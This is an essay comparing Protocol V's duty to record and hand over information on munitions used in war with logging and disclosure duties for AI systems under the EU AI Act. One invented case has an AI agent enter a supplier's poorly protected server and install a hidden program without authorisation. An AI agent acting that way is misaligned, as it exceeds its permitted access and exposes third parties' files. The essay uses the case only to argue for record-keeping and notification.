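# Protocol V's duty to record and hand over information on explosives used, as a model for logging and disclosing AI deployments

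## What Protocol V requires, and what an AI log is

Protocol V, the Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War, is an international treaty on the unexploded and abandoned munitions that remain after a war. It is one of several protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted it in 2003, and it entered into force on 12 November 2006. It obliges those who use explosives in war to record what they used and where, keep the record, and pass it on after the fighting to whoever controls the land. The side that fired the munitions usually knows more about where unexploded ones may lie than the people who will walk over that land.

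Firms that run AI systems have a similar advantage in knowledge, because the systems produce logs, or automatic records of what they did, which the firms generally keep to themselves. Someone turned down for a job or a loan may never learn that an AI system had a part in the decision. Such harm often falls on many people, each of whom may be unaware of it or unable to trace it to its source. Whether a duty modelled on Protocol V could get the relevant part of a log to someone able to act on it depends on who holds the log and on what the treaty requires, which is less than a short summary suggests.

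### Why remnants outlast a war

Some munitions always fail to explode. *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008), a guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), gives failure rates from 1 or 2 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the weapon's age and design, how an army stored and fired it, and the environment. At those rates, 10,000 shells leave between 100 and 4,000 live ones behind. These remain dangerous as they age. Humidity and temperature changes degrade them at a speed that differs between jungle, desert and tundra, and their response to human contact becomes harder to predict over the years.

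The casualties therefore continue long after the fighting. The GICHD guide reports that unexploded munitions killed 4,094 people and injured 8,774 in Poland between 1944 and 1989. In Laos, it counts about 11,000 victims from 1973 to 1997, of whom nearly a third or more were children. Recent worldwide totals are harder to use here because they combine explosive remnants with landmines, which Protocol V does not cover. Mine Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) gives such a combined total of 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024. Casualty counts also leave out families who lose their livelihoods because they are afraid to farm fields that may contain shells.

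A team that comes to clear such a field has to work out where to look and what it is likely to find. Without records from the side that fired, it starts by asking local people. The GICHD guide describes national surveys of this kind that take a year or more, and reports a common complaint that they can mark land with no explosives as hazardous and greatly exaggerate the area to clear. A second, technical survey then has to confirm or rule out each suspected area. A list of targets with coordinates gives the team a better place to begin, but the team still needs a survey because the contaminated ground may differ from the targeted ground, "sometimes significantly".

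The team needs to know more than the location. On 8 and 9 November 2012 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, brought together government officials, military officers and clearance specialists to discuss why states were struggling to carry out Article 4 of Protocol V, which covers records. The ICRC's summary report, *Identifying and Addressing Challenges to Implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (2013), names the formal presenters but not the people who spoke in discussion.

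One clearance specialist at the meeting described Libya, where different NATO states had used munitions with different fuses, some of them new technology. In a crowded city such as Tripoli, a team cannot always blow up a bomb where it lies. With technical information on the fuse, the team may be able to make the bomb safe and destroy it elsewhere, though some fuses do not allow this. The team cannot always tell which kind of fuse a bomb has by looking at it. Another specialist said that teams needed to know whether a fuse had a time delay, which determines whether residents can return at once, and whether the munition carried a device that sets it off when someone handles it, but that they could do without the fuse's exact design. Only the side that used the weapon, or its manufacturer, is likely to have the information teams need to hand.

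### How the Protocol came about, and who has joined

The ICRC first proposed the treaty after seeing how explosive remnants harmed civilians during and after conflicts. A group of governmental experts negotiated it in 2002 and 2003, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and states adopted it on 28 November 2003. An expert who took part in the negotiations told the 2012 meeting that the drafters thought Article 4 had the greatest potential of any provision to help clearance.

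UNODA's *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) records that 99 of the 128 parties to the parent Convention had accepted Protocol V by September 2025. The United Kingdom joined only on 13 November 2024. Several states with large armed forces remain outside. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a membership list from March 2025, shows that Iran, North Korea, Syria and Myanmar are outside the Convention, and so outside the Protocol. Egypt and Viet Nam signed the Convention in 1981 but have never become parties to it. Israel is a party to the Convention, but the ICRC's report of the 2012 meeting treats it as a state outside Protocol V at that time. The same report notes that Israel nevertheless gave information on the munitions it had used in Lebanon in 2006, and that the United States did so for Kosovo before it became a party to the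 Protocol.

The Protocol binds only its parties and applies only to remnants on a party's land, according to the treaty text reprinted in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023). On that wording, a member state that bombs a non-member's territory has no duty under the Protocol to hand over its records. Articles 3, 4 and 5 do not cover "existing" remnants, those already on a state's territory when the Protocol took effect for it. For these, affected states have only a right to seek help, which other parties must give if they are in a position to do so. The record-keeping duty therefore does not cover shells from the two world wars. It also excludes munitions from training exercises and civil unrest, because the treaty applies only to armed conflicts, whether between states or within one.

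### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires "High Contracting Parties", meaning the states that have joined, and "parties to an armed conflict" to record and retain information on their use or abandonment of explosive ordnance. The second phrase is broad enough to include a non-government side in a civil war. "Explosive ordnance" is the treaty's term for conventional munitions that contain explosives, except mines, booby traps and similar devices. The duty covers every use because nobody knows at the moment of firing which shells will fail, and it would be too late to start recording once they had.

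The same paragraph gives the purposes of the record: rapid marking and clearance, risk education, and information for both the party in control of the territory and the civilians who live there. It requires states to record and retain information only "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". A state may have grounds to keep a record secret, but paragraph 1 does not include security as a reason to record less or to make no record at all.

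An army would struggle to improvise such a record in the middle of a battle, so Article 11 requires each state to have its armed forces issue instructions and operating procedures and train their personnel. Most experts at the 2012 meeting read Articles 4 and 11 together as a duty to set up the recording system in peacetime. One disagreed, arguing that the duty begins only when a state is engaged in a conflict or a military operation.

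Paragraph 2 covers the handover of recorded information to those who can act on it. Whoever has used or abandoned munitions that may have become explosive remnants must make the information available "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". A clearance specialist reminded the 2012 meeting that active hostilities can end well before a peace agreement. This matters because displaced people go home as soon as the shooting stops in their area.

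The first recipient is the party in control of the affected area, which may well be the recent enemy, so the paragraph lets the two sides deal directly or through a third party that both accept, such as the United Nations. Other organisations can receive the information "upon request", but only if the party that holds it is satisfied that they are doing, or will do, clearance or risk education in the area. Paragraph 1 gives civilians' need for information as one of the reasons to keep records, but paragraph 2 does not list civilians as recipients or give them a right to request the information.

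The duty to hand over information also has two exceptions. A party must do so only "as far as practicable" and subject to its "legitimate security interests". The Protocol defines neither phrase. The closest it comes is Article 5, which describes feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practicably possible" in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. The Protocol doesn't appoint anyone to rule on security claims. Parties undertake to consult one another when they disagree about what the text means, so a state that wants to withhold a record initially decides for itself whether its reasons are sufficient.

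Under paragraph 3, states "should have regard to" the first part of the Technical Annex when they record and hand over this information. That part lists what to record and release, and following it is voluntary.

### What the information is for: Articles 3 and 5

Article 4 makes little sense without Article 3, which requires the party in control of the territory to clear it, whoever fired the munitions. As soon as feasible after active hostilities end, that party must survey the threat, set priorities, mark and clear the remnants, and raise the resources to do so. It must begin with areas that pose a serious humanitarian risk. A user of explosives that does not control the land has the lighter duty of providing money, equipment, technical advice or people "where feasible".

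Suppose one state shells a valley and then withdraws, leaving its neighbour in control. The neighbour must clear the valley, though it fired nothing there and does not know what to look for. The withdrawing state has a list of what it fired but no longer has access to the ground. Article 4 requires it to hand over that list, which costs it far less than clearing the valley would. The arrangement depends on the recipient having both the duty and the means to use the information.

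Clearance can take years. In the meantime, Article 5 requires the party in control to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, which may include warnings, risk education, fencing and monitoring. These precautions also depend on the firing side's records, since a warning helps most when it names the right fields and shows what the munition looks like. At the 2012 meeting, a clearance specialist asked states to supply pictures for this purpose. Information thus passes from the user of the explosives to the party in control, and then to the villages. Article 6 separately requires a party, on request and as far as feasible, to tell humanitarian organisations where it knows there are remnants in the territory where they work.

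### AI logs, providers and deployers

An AI log is an automatically made record of what an AI system did, when, on what input and with what result. If an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, for example, a log entry might contain the date and time, the version of the system, a reference number for the applicant, the application itself, the score, and whether the application went on to a recruiter. A single entry is little evidence of whether the system is fair, but thousands together can reveal a pattern that no applicant could see, such as a fall in older people's scores after an update, provided that the log or the employer's other files also contain applicants' ages. The log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other computer systems, instead records the steps the agent took, such as the commands it sent, the machines it contacted and the replies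 it received.

The EU AI Act, the EU's general AI law from 2024, uses the word "log" in much the same sense. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a set of categories that includes hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the article sets out what the log must help people do, such as spot risks and monitor the system in operation, but not what it must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match,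 and the people who verified the result.

A system like this has a provider and a deployer. The provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A person who uses an AI system privately is neither. A firm that builds a system and then uses it on its own applicants is both. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for sifting applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role.

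Who holds the log depends mostly on where the software runs. If the employer reaches the system over the internet, the entries are usually stored on the provider's servers, and the employer sees as much of them as its account allows. If the employer runs the system on its own machines, the log stays there and the provider may never see it. If the provider built its product on another company's model, that company may hold part of the record. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require both provider and deployer to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Like the first paragraph of Protocol V's Article 4, these articles require the holder to keep the record. They do not require it to send the log to the applicant, who ordinarily has no copy.

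### When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

These logging duties are not yet in force. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities that firms would need were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. They apply from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendment postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 together, so the duty to make logs possible and the duty to keep them start at the same time.

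Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. The preamble to the amending law extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Protocol V also exempts the past, but its exemption depends on when the remnant came into being, so it covers an old shell that an army fires today and that fails to explode. Under the AI Act, the exemption depends on when the design first reached the market. A private employer could buy a hiring system in 2027, still use it to reject applicants in 2029, and not have to log those decisions under the Act as long as the design stays the same.

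## Deciding who must record, who must be told, and about what

A start date for logging does not settle who must account to whom. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithms, uses Mark Bovens's model, in which one party, the actor, owes an account to another, the forum. A law that creates such a relationship has to identify the actors, the activities they must account for, and the forums. Under Article 4 of Protocol V, the actor is the user of the munitions, and the main forum is the party in control of the land.

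Some states have misunderstood whom Article 4 binds. At the 2012 meeting on the article, a United Nations official who had analysed national reports said that some states declared it inapplicable because their own territory had no contamination. The ICRC summary suggests that they may have confused it with Article 3, the duty to clear land that one controls. A state whose army fights only abroad can still owe a great deal of information about land it has never held. A firm that deploys AI could make the same mistake by checking for damage only in its own systems.

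### Munitions that AI systems aim

The Protocol already applies when an army lets AI software choose the target for a shell, because it defines explosive ordnance by what a munition contains, regardless of who or what aimed it. The army must still record the shell and hand over the information afterwards. A clearance team doesn't need to know why the software chose that target, and Article 4 does not require the army to record the reason. An investigator would want to know the reason, and may struggle to reconstruct it later. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Aurel Sari, points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, which components spot, confirm and strike a target may change with the circumstances.

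States have discussed separate rules for such weapons under the same Convention, in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, contains no duty to log each use or hand over records. The closest provision would have states set up "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The experts adopted their final version on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that this version removed references to traceability, though the December draft already lacked the word, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later summarised the agreed elements for states preparing the Convention's Review Conference.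 He listed measures on responsibility and accountability but did not mention record-keeping, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The talks have therefore added no binding duty to record how software chooses a target, and Article 4 still applies to any explosives the software helps to launch.

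### Two invented cases

Most AI systems do not launch weapons. Whether Article 4 can serve as a model for them depends on whether they share certain features of shelling that the treaty's drafters could take for granted. The side that fires knows what it fired and roughly where. Unexploded shells stay where they fell, on ground that one identifiable authority controls and can clear. The fighting ends, which fixes a time for the handover. The user is usually a state, with a chain of command and archives. Two invented cases show how far these features hold outside war.

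In the agent case, an employee of a haulage company asks an AI agent to collect delivery times from the company's suppliers. The agent runs on the servers of the AI firm that provides it. It finds a poorly protected server at one supplier and installs a small program that sends the delivery times back every night. The program also lets anyone who finds it read the supplier's other files. The employee sees only a table of delivery times, and the program stays on the server until somebody deletes it. The details are made up, though AI agents did enter outside organisations' systems in 2026.

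In the hiring case, a large employer uses a software company's system to screen 200,000 job applicants a year. The system rejects 160,000 of them before a recruiter sees their applications. It wrongly rejects 2 per cent of all applicants, so 4,000 people a year, or about 11 a day, lose a chance they should have had. These people do not know one another, and most have no reason to suspect the software. The employer renews its licence for the system every year, so no event marks the end of its use.

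| What makes Article 4 workable | Agent case | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows what it used and where | Holds, if someone reads the log | Bends: the employer knows whom it rejected, but not whom it rejected wrongly |
| The danger stays in place | Holds for the program, though copies can spread | Fails |
| One authority controls the place and can act | Holds | Fails |
| An end to the use starts the clock | Bends: discovery is a better start | Fails |
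| The user is a state with archives | Bends: a firm has logs, a private user may have none | Bends: firms have logs but may not last |

### What the user knows

Experts at the 2012 meeting said that computerised artillery systems log some of the information automatically, and software can likewise log an AI agent's actions as they happen. But an army usually picks a target before it fires, and its gunners know that they have shelled it. Nobody at the haulage company chose the supplier's server as a destination. The agent chose it along the way, and the only trace is in a log that might go unread unless something looks wrong. Because the company can enter a supplier's server without knowing it, an AI version of Article 4 would need to add a duty to search the logs for actions on other people's machines.

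The employer in the hiring case has a better idea of "where" than any army, since it holds a name and an email address for every application. But it doesn't know which rejections were wrong. An army seems at first to be in the same position. If it fires 200,000 shells and 2 per cent fail, it leaves 4,000 live ones behind without knowing which they are.

A clearance team can recognise a shell when it digs one up, but an applicant who opens a rejection email cannot tell whether it is one of the 4,000 mistaken rejections or one of the other 156,000. An outsider who reads the log cannot tell either, because the entry contains the score the system gave, not the score the applicant deserved. To find the mistakes, somebody has to judge the applications again. If recruiters re-read 1,000 of the 160,000 rejected applications, chosen at random, they should expect to find about 25 mistakes. That would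 be enough to show that the system has a problem, but it would identify only 25 of the 4,000 people. To find nearly all of them, the recruiters would have to re-read nearly all the rejected applications, which is the work the employer bought the system to avoid.

A record of use is therefore less useful in the hiring case than on a battlefield, unless the recipient can also test the decisions. The record can reveal a pattern more easily than it can identify the individuals who were disadvantaged.

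### Whether the danger stays, and who can remove it

Like a shell, the program in the agent case has a location, and the supplier can delete it from the server it is on. But programs copy more easily than shells. The supplier's backups may contain the program, so staff who restore an old backup a month later could bring it back. An intruder may also have already found the program and taken files. So the supplier needs to know when the program arrived and what it did, as well as where it is.

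Records of unexploded shells stay useful for longer than records of hiring decisions. A shell can still kill after ten years, so its coordinates are still worth having. When a screening system wrongly rejects an applicant, the loss happens at once, and the employer gives the job to someone else. A log of that decision might support a claim for compensation ten years later, but it cannot reopen the vacancy. The screening system, however, remains and will go on making the same kind of mistake. The record is therefore most useful while the employer can still correct the system and reconsider people for jobs that remain open.

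The supplier in the agent case is about as close to a party in control as we are likely to find with AI. It runs the server, has staff with access to it, and presumably wants the program removed. The haulage company or the AI firm may have some trouble identifying the supplier, because a log may show only an IP address belonging to a company that rents out servers. That company can pass the message on to the supplier, much as the United Nations can carry information between two armies.

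Nobody holds an equivalent position in the hiring case. Applicants can ask the employer to reconsider their own applications, but only the employer and the software company can change the screening system. In the terms of Protocol V, the employer is both the side that fired and the party in control of the land, so a rule requiring it to send the records to itself would achieve nothing. The records have to go to someone outside who has powers that the applicants lack.

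### When the clock starts

Article 4 can base its deadline on the end of active hostilities because fighting eventually stops in most places. An army also has a reason to wait, since a list of its strikes could help the enemy while the fighting continues.

Neither point carries over well to the agent case. The agent may finish its task within the hour, while the program it left behind keeps running. The two firms have no enemy to keep the news from, though they may need a little time to stop the agent from doing the same thing elsewhere. It would be better to start the clock when either firm learns that the agent has entered the supplier's server. But a firm that never reads its logs would not learn of the entry, so the clock would also have to start when a reasonable search of the logs would have revealed it.

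In the hiring case, a duty that applied only after use ended would never fall due. A law could instead require notice with each decision, so that applicants learn straight away that software had a part in rejecting them, although nobody yet knows whether the rejection was wrong. It could require figures every three months, each set covering about 50,000 applications, including about 1,000 wrongful rejections that the employer has yet to identify. Or it could require notice when the employer or the software company finds a fault. This would help the rejected applicants most, but the employer could put it off indefinitely by not looking for faults. Regular figures are the best protection against that, because they fall due whether or not anyone has found a problem.

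### Who keeps the archive

States have military archives and, under Article 11, a duty to train their forces in keeping records, but having an archive does not guarantee that anyone makes a record. The official who coordinated reporting under the Protocol still found "a low level of implementation of Article 4" in the assessment that led to the 2012 meeting.

Firms have a clear advantage over armies, because software can write a log entry far more easily than a soldier under fire can fill in a form. But firms are less permanent. They close, merge and change suppliers, and a log on a provider's server may disappear when a customer closes its account. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may keep no log. Firms also far outnumber states, since any business with a subscription can become a deployer. A law would probably get better records by relying on the far smaller number of providers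 than by relying on each small deployer to build its own archive, at least where the log is already on the provider's servers.

### Choosing who owes the duty

Protocol V could require the same party to record and hand over information because the side that fires explosives normally knows what it used and has a way to reach the other side. With AI, one firm may have the information while another is in contact with those who need it.

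Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records from a system, which describe what it did, from records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. For munitions, the rough equivalents are the army's list of strikes and the manufacturer's knowledge of the fuse, but Article 4 puts the duty on the army alone.

In the agent case, the AI firm holds the log because the agent ran on its servers. Its engineers can interpret the entries, and it can check whether the agent did the same thing for other customers, but it has never dealt with the supplier. The haulage company already does business with the supplier and has its phone number, but the only part of the agent's work it has seen is the table of delivery times. The employee knows what the request was for, which neither firm's automatic records contain. Chappidi and colleagues note that a person has to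 write down information of this kind, such as the reason for a user's action.

Even so, the employee is not a good choice to carry the duty, because they saw the least of what the agent did and may have the most to fear from reporting it. A survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them. It would be reasonable to ask the employee to keep the original instruction and report anything odd, but the supplier's safety should not depend on the employee doing so.

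The AI firm should therefore keep the record, and the haulage company should tell the supplier. For this to work, the AI firm must pass what it finds to the haulage company, and must contact the supplier itself if the haulage company does not. It must also contact the supplier when a private person started the agent, because there is then no other firm to do it. If the agent runs on the haulage company's own machines, the haulage company holds the log and so must keep the record.

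Each firm may wait for the other to tell the supplier. Protocol V largely avoids this problem because each army is responsible for its own munitions, even when several fight side by side. The simplest solution for AI is to hold both firms responsible until one has told the supplier. The supplier might then get two messages about the same program, but this is a minor drawback.

The division in the hiring case is similar, but the employer knows more. It has the applicants' addresses, knows whom it hired, and may have set the score below which the system rejects people. The software company knows when it changed the system and can compare results across many employers, so it might be the first to notice that an update had lowered older applicants' scores. The employer should owe the duty to the applicants, and the software company should have to tell the employer and any regulator about known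 faults.

A small employer may be unable to interpret the records, which is a good reason to make the software company supply its explanation in plain language. Any employer also has a reason to stay silent, because a notice invites claims. This is an enforcement problem, and moving the whole duty to the software company would not solve it, because that company has the same reason to stay silent and may not have the applicants' addresses.

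### Choosing who receives the information

The information a recipient needs depends on what that recipient can do. According to Chappidi and colleagues, information that supports accountability should be relevant, accurate, proportionate to the openness required, and comprehensible to whoever receives it. An extract from the agent's log could meet all four requirements for the supplier's security staff, but a file of 200,000 hiring decisions would meet few of them for a rejected applicant.

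In the agent case, the supplier should be told first. Telling a regulator becomes useful if the supplier does not respond, or if the same program has turned up at many organisations. The public should be told later, because naming the server before the supplier has deleted the program would show intruders where to look. Describing the program after it has been deleted still lets other organisations check their own machines.

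In the hiring case, each party that might be told can do only part of what is needed. Applicants can correct a factual mistake, ask for a second look or bring a claim, but they cannot see the pattern across applications. Since nobody can identify the 4,000 people wrongly rejected, the employer would have to notify all 160,000 whom the system rejected, and 39 of every 40 notices would go to someone rejected correctly. Many people would ignore the notice, and those who do not know that software was involved would be hard to reach. Still, without a notice, an applicant has little reason to ask for anything.

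A regulator is the nearest substitute for a party in control, because it can compare employers, require access to whole logs and order changes if the law gives it those powers. It would need applicants' ages as well as their scores, and staff who can analyse both. Even if it got the system corrected for next year's applicants, this year's might not get back the jobs they lost.

Like the clearance organisations in Protocol V, trade unions and consumer bodies have expertise and act on other people's behalf. But if the holder of the information decided who qualified to receive it, as under Article 4, an employer could turn away its most persistent critic. A regulator should decide instead. Unions mainly represent people who have jobs, and the rejected applicants may not belong to a union, so a consumer or anti-discrimination body might suit them better.

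The log itself is hardest to share with the public. A list of strikes contains coordinates and types of munition, with little or nothing about identifiable people, whereas a hiring log can contain 200,000 job applications. Chappidi and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability often include information about the people who use a system or are subject to it, which raises surveillance and privacy problems. Only totals should therefore be published, such as how many people the system screened, what share of each age group it rejected, and when the software changed. Journalists and researchers could spot a suspicious fall in these figures, and the regulator could then inspect the log.

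In the hiring case, the regulator is the best main recipient, and each applicant should also get a short notice. This differs substantially from Protocol V, which gives the information to a party that must clear the danger itself, because a regulator can only make the employer clear it.

### What should trigger the duty

Article 4 requires recording in more situations than it requires handover, but neither duty depends on anyone having been hurt. An AI duty that applied only to known harm would give firms a reason not to look for harm.

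The equivalent for agents would be to record every action and to notify an outside organisation whenever the agent changed something in that organisation's systems without permission. The duty to notify would cover the program from the night it arrived, even though the haulage company had no idea it was dangerous. It would leave out the many times an agent only reads a public web page. It would also miss an agent that copied confidential files and left nothing behind, so unauthorised reading needs to trigger notification too.

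In hiring, the employer would record every decision, notify everyone the system rejected, and send the regulator figures on both accepted and rejected applicants. The regulator would need both to work out whether the system treated one group worse than another.

An employer's list of complaints cannot replace either record, because it covers only harm that people have already noticed. In the hiring case, it would include only applicants who suspected the software, and there may be none. The experts at the 2012 meeting considered a similar substitution when they discussed whether software built to map contaminated land could also record what an army had fired. Some suggested that the two tasks needed separate systems.

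## Recording each use and keeping the record

A duty to record every shell or every AI decision is useful only if the records include what the recipient needs. Protocol V lists what a record should contain in its *Technical Annex*, but states follow the annex voluntarily.

Under the annex, a state should record, as accurately as it can, the location of the areas it targeted with munitions that may have failed to explode, the approximate number used there, their type and nature, and the general location of known and probable unexploded ones. For munitions that an army has to leave behind, the state should record the location of each site and the types and approximate amount there.

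The list of what the state should later release is longer. It adds how to recognise a munition by its colour, size, shape and markings, and how to dispose of it safely. For abandoned stocks, it also includes the packing, the state of readiness and any booby traps nearby. The soldier mainly needs to record the location, number and type of munitions, because an office can look up a shell's colour and markings after the war. The annex's only standard for storage is that the state can retrieve and release the information. It sets no period for keeping it.

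Even these few details support a useful estimate. The United Nations estimated that cluster munitions scattered about 4 million bomblets, or small bombs, over southern Lebanon in the 2006 war, and that about 25 per cent failed to explode. That leaves about 1 million unexploded bomblets. A failure rate of 10 per cent would leave 400,000, and 40 per cent would leave 1.6 million, so the estimate depends heavily on a rate that has to come from tests or field counts. The UN made its estimate without Israel's detailed strike data, which it did not receive until 2009.

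With a record of each strike, a clearance team can make the same calculation field by field. If 800 bomblets fell on an orchard, the team should expect about 200 live ones, and if it has found only 40, it should keep looking. According to the ICRC's report of the 2012 meeting on Article 4, the Australian military was working on a similar method for smaller weapons, which combined the number of firefights, the ammunition used and the expected share of duds.

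### How armies filled in the list

Ireland set up a working group after joining the Protocol, consulted every branch that uses explosives and tried a prototype recording system in one brigade. In 2011 it introduced the adjusted system across its forces, including units abroad. Colonel Jim Burke described the electronic form to the 2012 meeting. For the target, soldiers enter the range, bearing, altitude, shell type, fuse type, calibre and number of rounds. For the point of impact, they enter the coordinates, the number of rounds and how widely they spread. They can also note suspected duds, or the percentage of duds expected from that weapon. Each brigade headquarters collects the entries and forwards them to a joint operations centre.

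Soldiers are not expected to fill in every box. The Irish forces learned from an exercise in Chad that after a major engagement they might know only how many grenades they had used in a certain grid square. Burke thought they should at least be able to give the general area, the number of rounds, the type of fuse and how to make it safe. He also said the forces had needed some convincing, because recording was a significant extra burden. Ireland applies the system to all use of explosives, in peacetime and war, so that soldiers get used to it.

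France decided not to record what its infantry fired, including mortars under 81 mm. For these weapons, soldiers had to note only the general area of the fighting. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot told the ICRC's meeting that no state could expect soldiers to write down details under enemy fire. He argued that France's approach met the duty to record "to the maximum extent possible", and that a very strict reading of it would discourage other states from joining the protocol. A clearance specialist confirmed that many states considering membership were worried about small weapons.

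Most of the experts still thought that Article 4 did not allow a blanket exclusion of infantry weapons. They accepted that an infantry unit cannot give a precise location for every grenade, but said it must at least record details such as the number of rounds, their type and the general location. Ireland's experience supports them, since it shows that an army can keep a less detailed record instead of none. The ICRC later recommended the same approach, in which states record every calibre but vary the level of detail.

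An AI firm could make France's choice and log only the actions it considers important. In the agent case, an AI agent collecting delivery times leaves a program on a supplier's server. Installing the program is one small action among perhaps thousands, and a log that kept a random 1 per cent of actions would miss it 99 times out of 100.

Even a complete record can mislead if its terms are undefined. Daniel Eriksson of the GICHD told the 2012 meeting that one air strike can have several "target points", such as the point intended at take-off, the point intended en route, the actual target and the point in the later damage assessment. States and clearance organisations had not agreed which one to share. If a pilot diverts to a second target ten kilometres away, a clearance team given the point intended at take-off will search the wrong place.

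A hiring log can be just as ambiguous. The system might score an applicant 61 out of 100, which is a rejection if the cut-off is 65, and a recruiter might then overrule that rejection. A column headed "result" could contain the score, the rejection or the recruiter's decision.

The UN Mine Action Service produced a standard form with fixed definitions, the Generic Electronic Template, after states made Article 4 a priority in 2007. By 2012 many experts at the ICRC's meeting saw it as a starting point at best. One government expert said it was incompatible with national data systems. A clearance specialist said armies could release information faster in its original format than by copying it into the template. Another government expert disagreed, saying his forces used it successfully as guidance and that states should modernise it and adopt it as a common format. The meeting's rapporteur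 on recording called it outdated, except perhaps for states with no system at all.

Some experts preferred a short list of minimum contents, with each state free to design its own form. This approach would also suit AI better, because firms already keep logs in many formats and a regulator can convert a file more easily than recover a detail that nobody recorded. The list would still need definitions, because Eriksson found that different labels, and even different spellings, could change how people interpreted the data.

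### Why a count of 4,000 is not enough

The Lebanon calculation also works for the hiring case, where an error rate of 2 per cent on 200,000 applications gives the 4,000 people wrongly rejected each year. A regulator could use that figure to decide whether to investigate. But an employer that wants to reconsider those people needs to know who they are, whereas a clearance team can search a field without a list of the bomblets in it.

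A log can hold enough information for someone to work out later who was affected by a particular fault, even though it can't reliably record wrongful rejections as they happen, because nobody knows about them at the time. Suppose the software company finds in October that the version it supplied in March misread employment dates written in words, and so treated some experienced applicants as beginners. The employer received about 16,700 applications in March. If the log contains each application and the software version that processed it, staff can pick out the 1,000 or so with dates in words and run them through the corrected system. They might find 60 people who should have gone on to a recruiter.

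Without knowing the version, the staff would have to search all 200,000 of the year's applications, and they could not search at all without the applications themselves. Even with both, they would have found only 60 of the 4,000. Other faults would need different searches, and some mistakes have no common feature to search for.

Scoring the same application again can also give a different score for reasons unrelated to the fault. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a paper on what AI systems must record to make a decision's cause traceable, cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab. They gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, at a setting meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The log therefore needs to keep the original score, and staff should run both the old and the corrected versions several times before concluding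 that the fault caused the difference.

### What the AI Act requires of a log

The AI Act does not require a hiring log to contain any of this. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events that help identify when it may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Mahale finds that, apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, the Act sets no minimum log content for any use in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring.

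*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in a firm's compliance, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. This list is not in the Act, but a firm would do well to log all six.

These articles probably would not cover the haulage company's agent, because collecting delivery times is not a high-risk use. They also contain no specific rules for agents that are high-risk. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session, and Mahale found that the words "agent" and "agentic" do not appear in the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems.

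Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial-services law.

Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years. This documentation is the provider's description of the system, including its capabilities, limitations, training data and tests, according to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). Mahale observes that the description of how the system was supposed to work is therefore kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did.

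The Act also introduces the right to an explanation sixteen months before the logging duties. People affected by certain high-risk decisions have had that right under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, but until December 2027 the Act does not require anyone to keep a log from which to explain the decision.

### The draft logging standards

Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the missing detail. But as Mahale points out, the European Commission asked the standards bodies only to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". The request therefore refers them back to the Act for details that the Act left to the standard.

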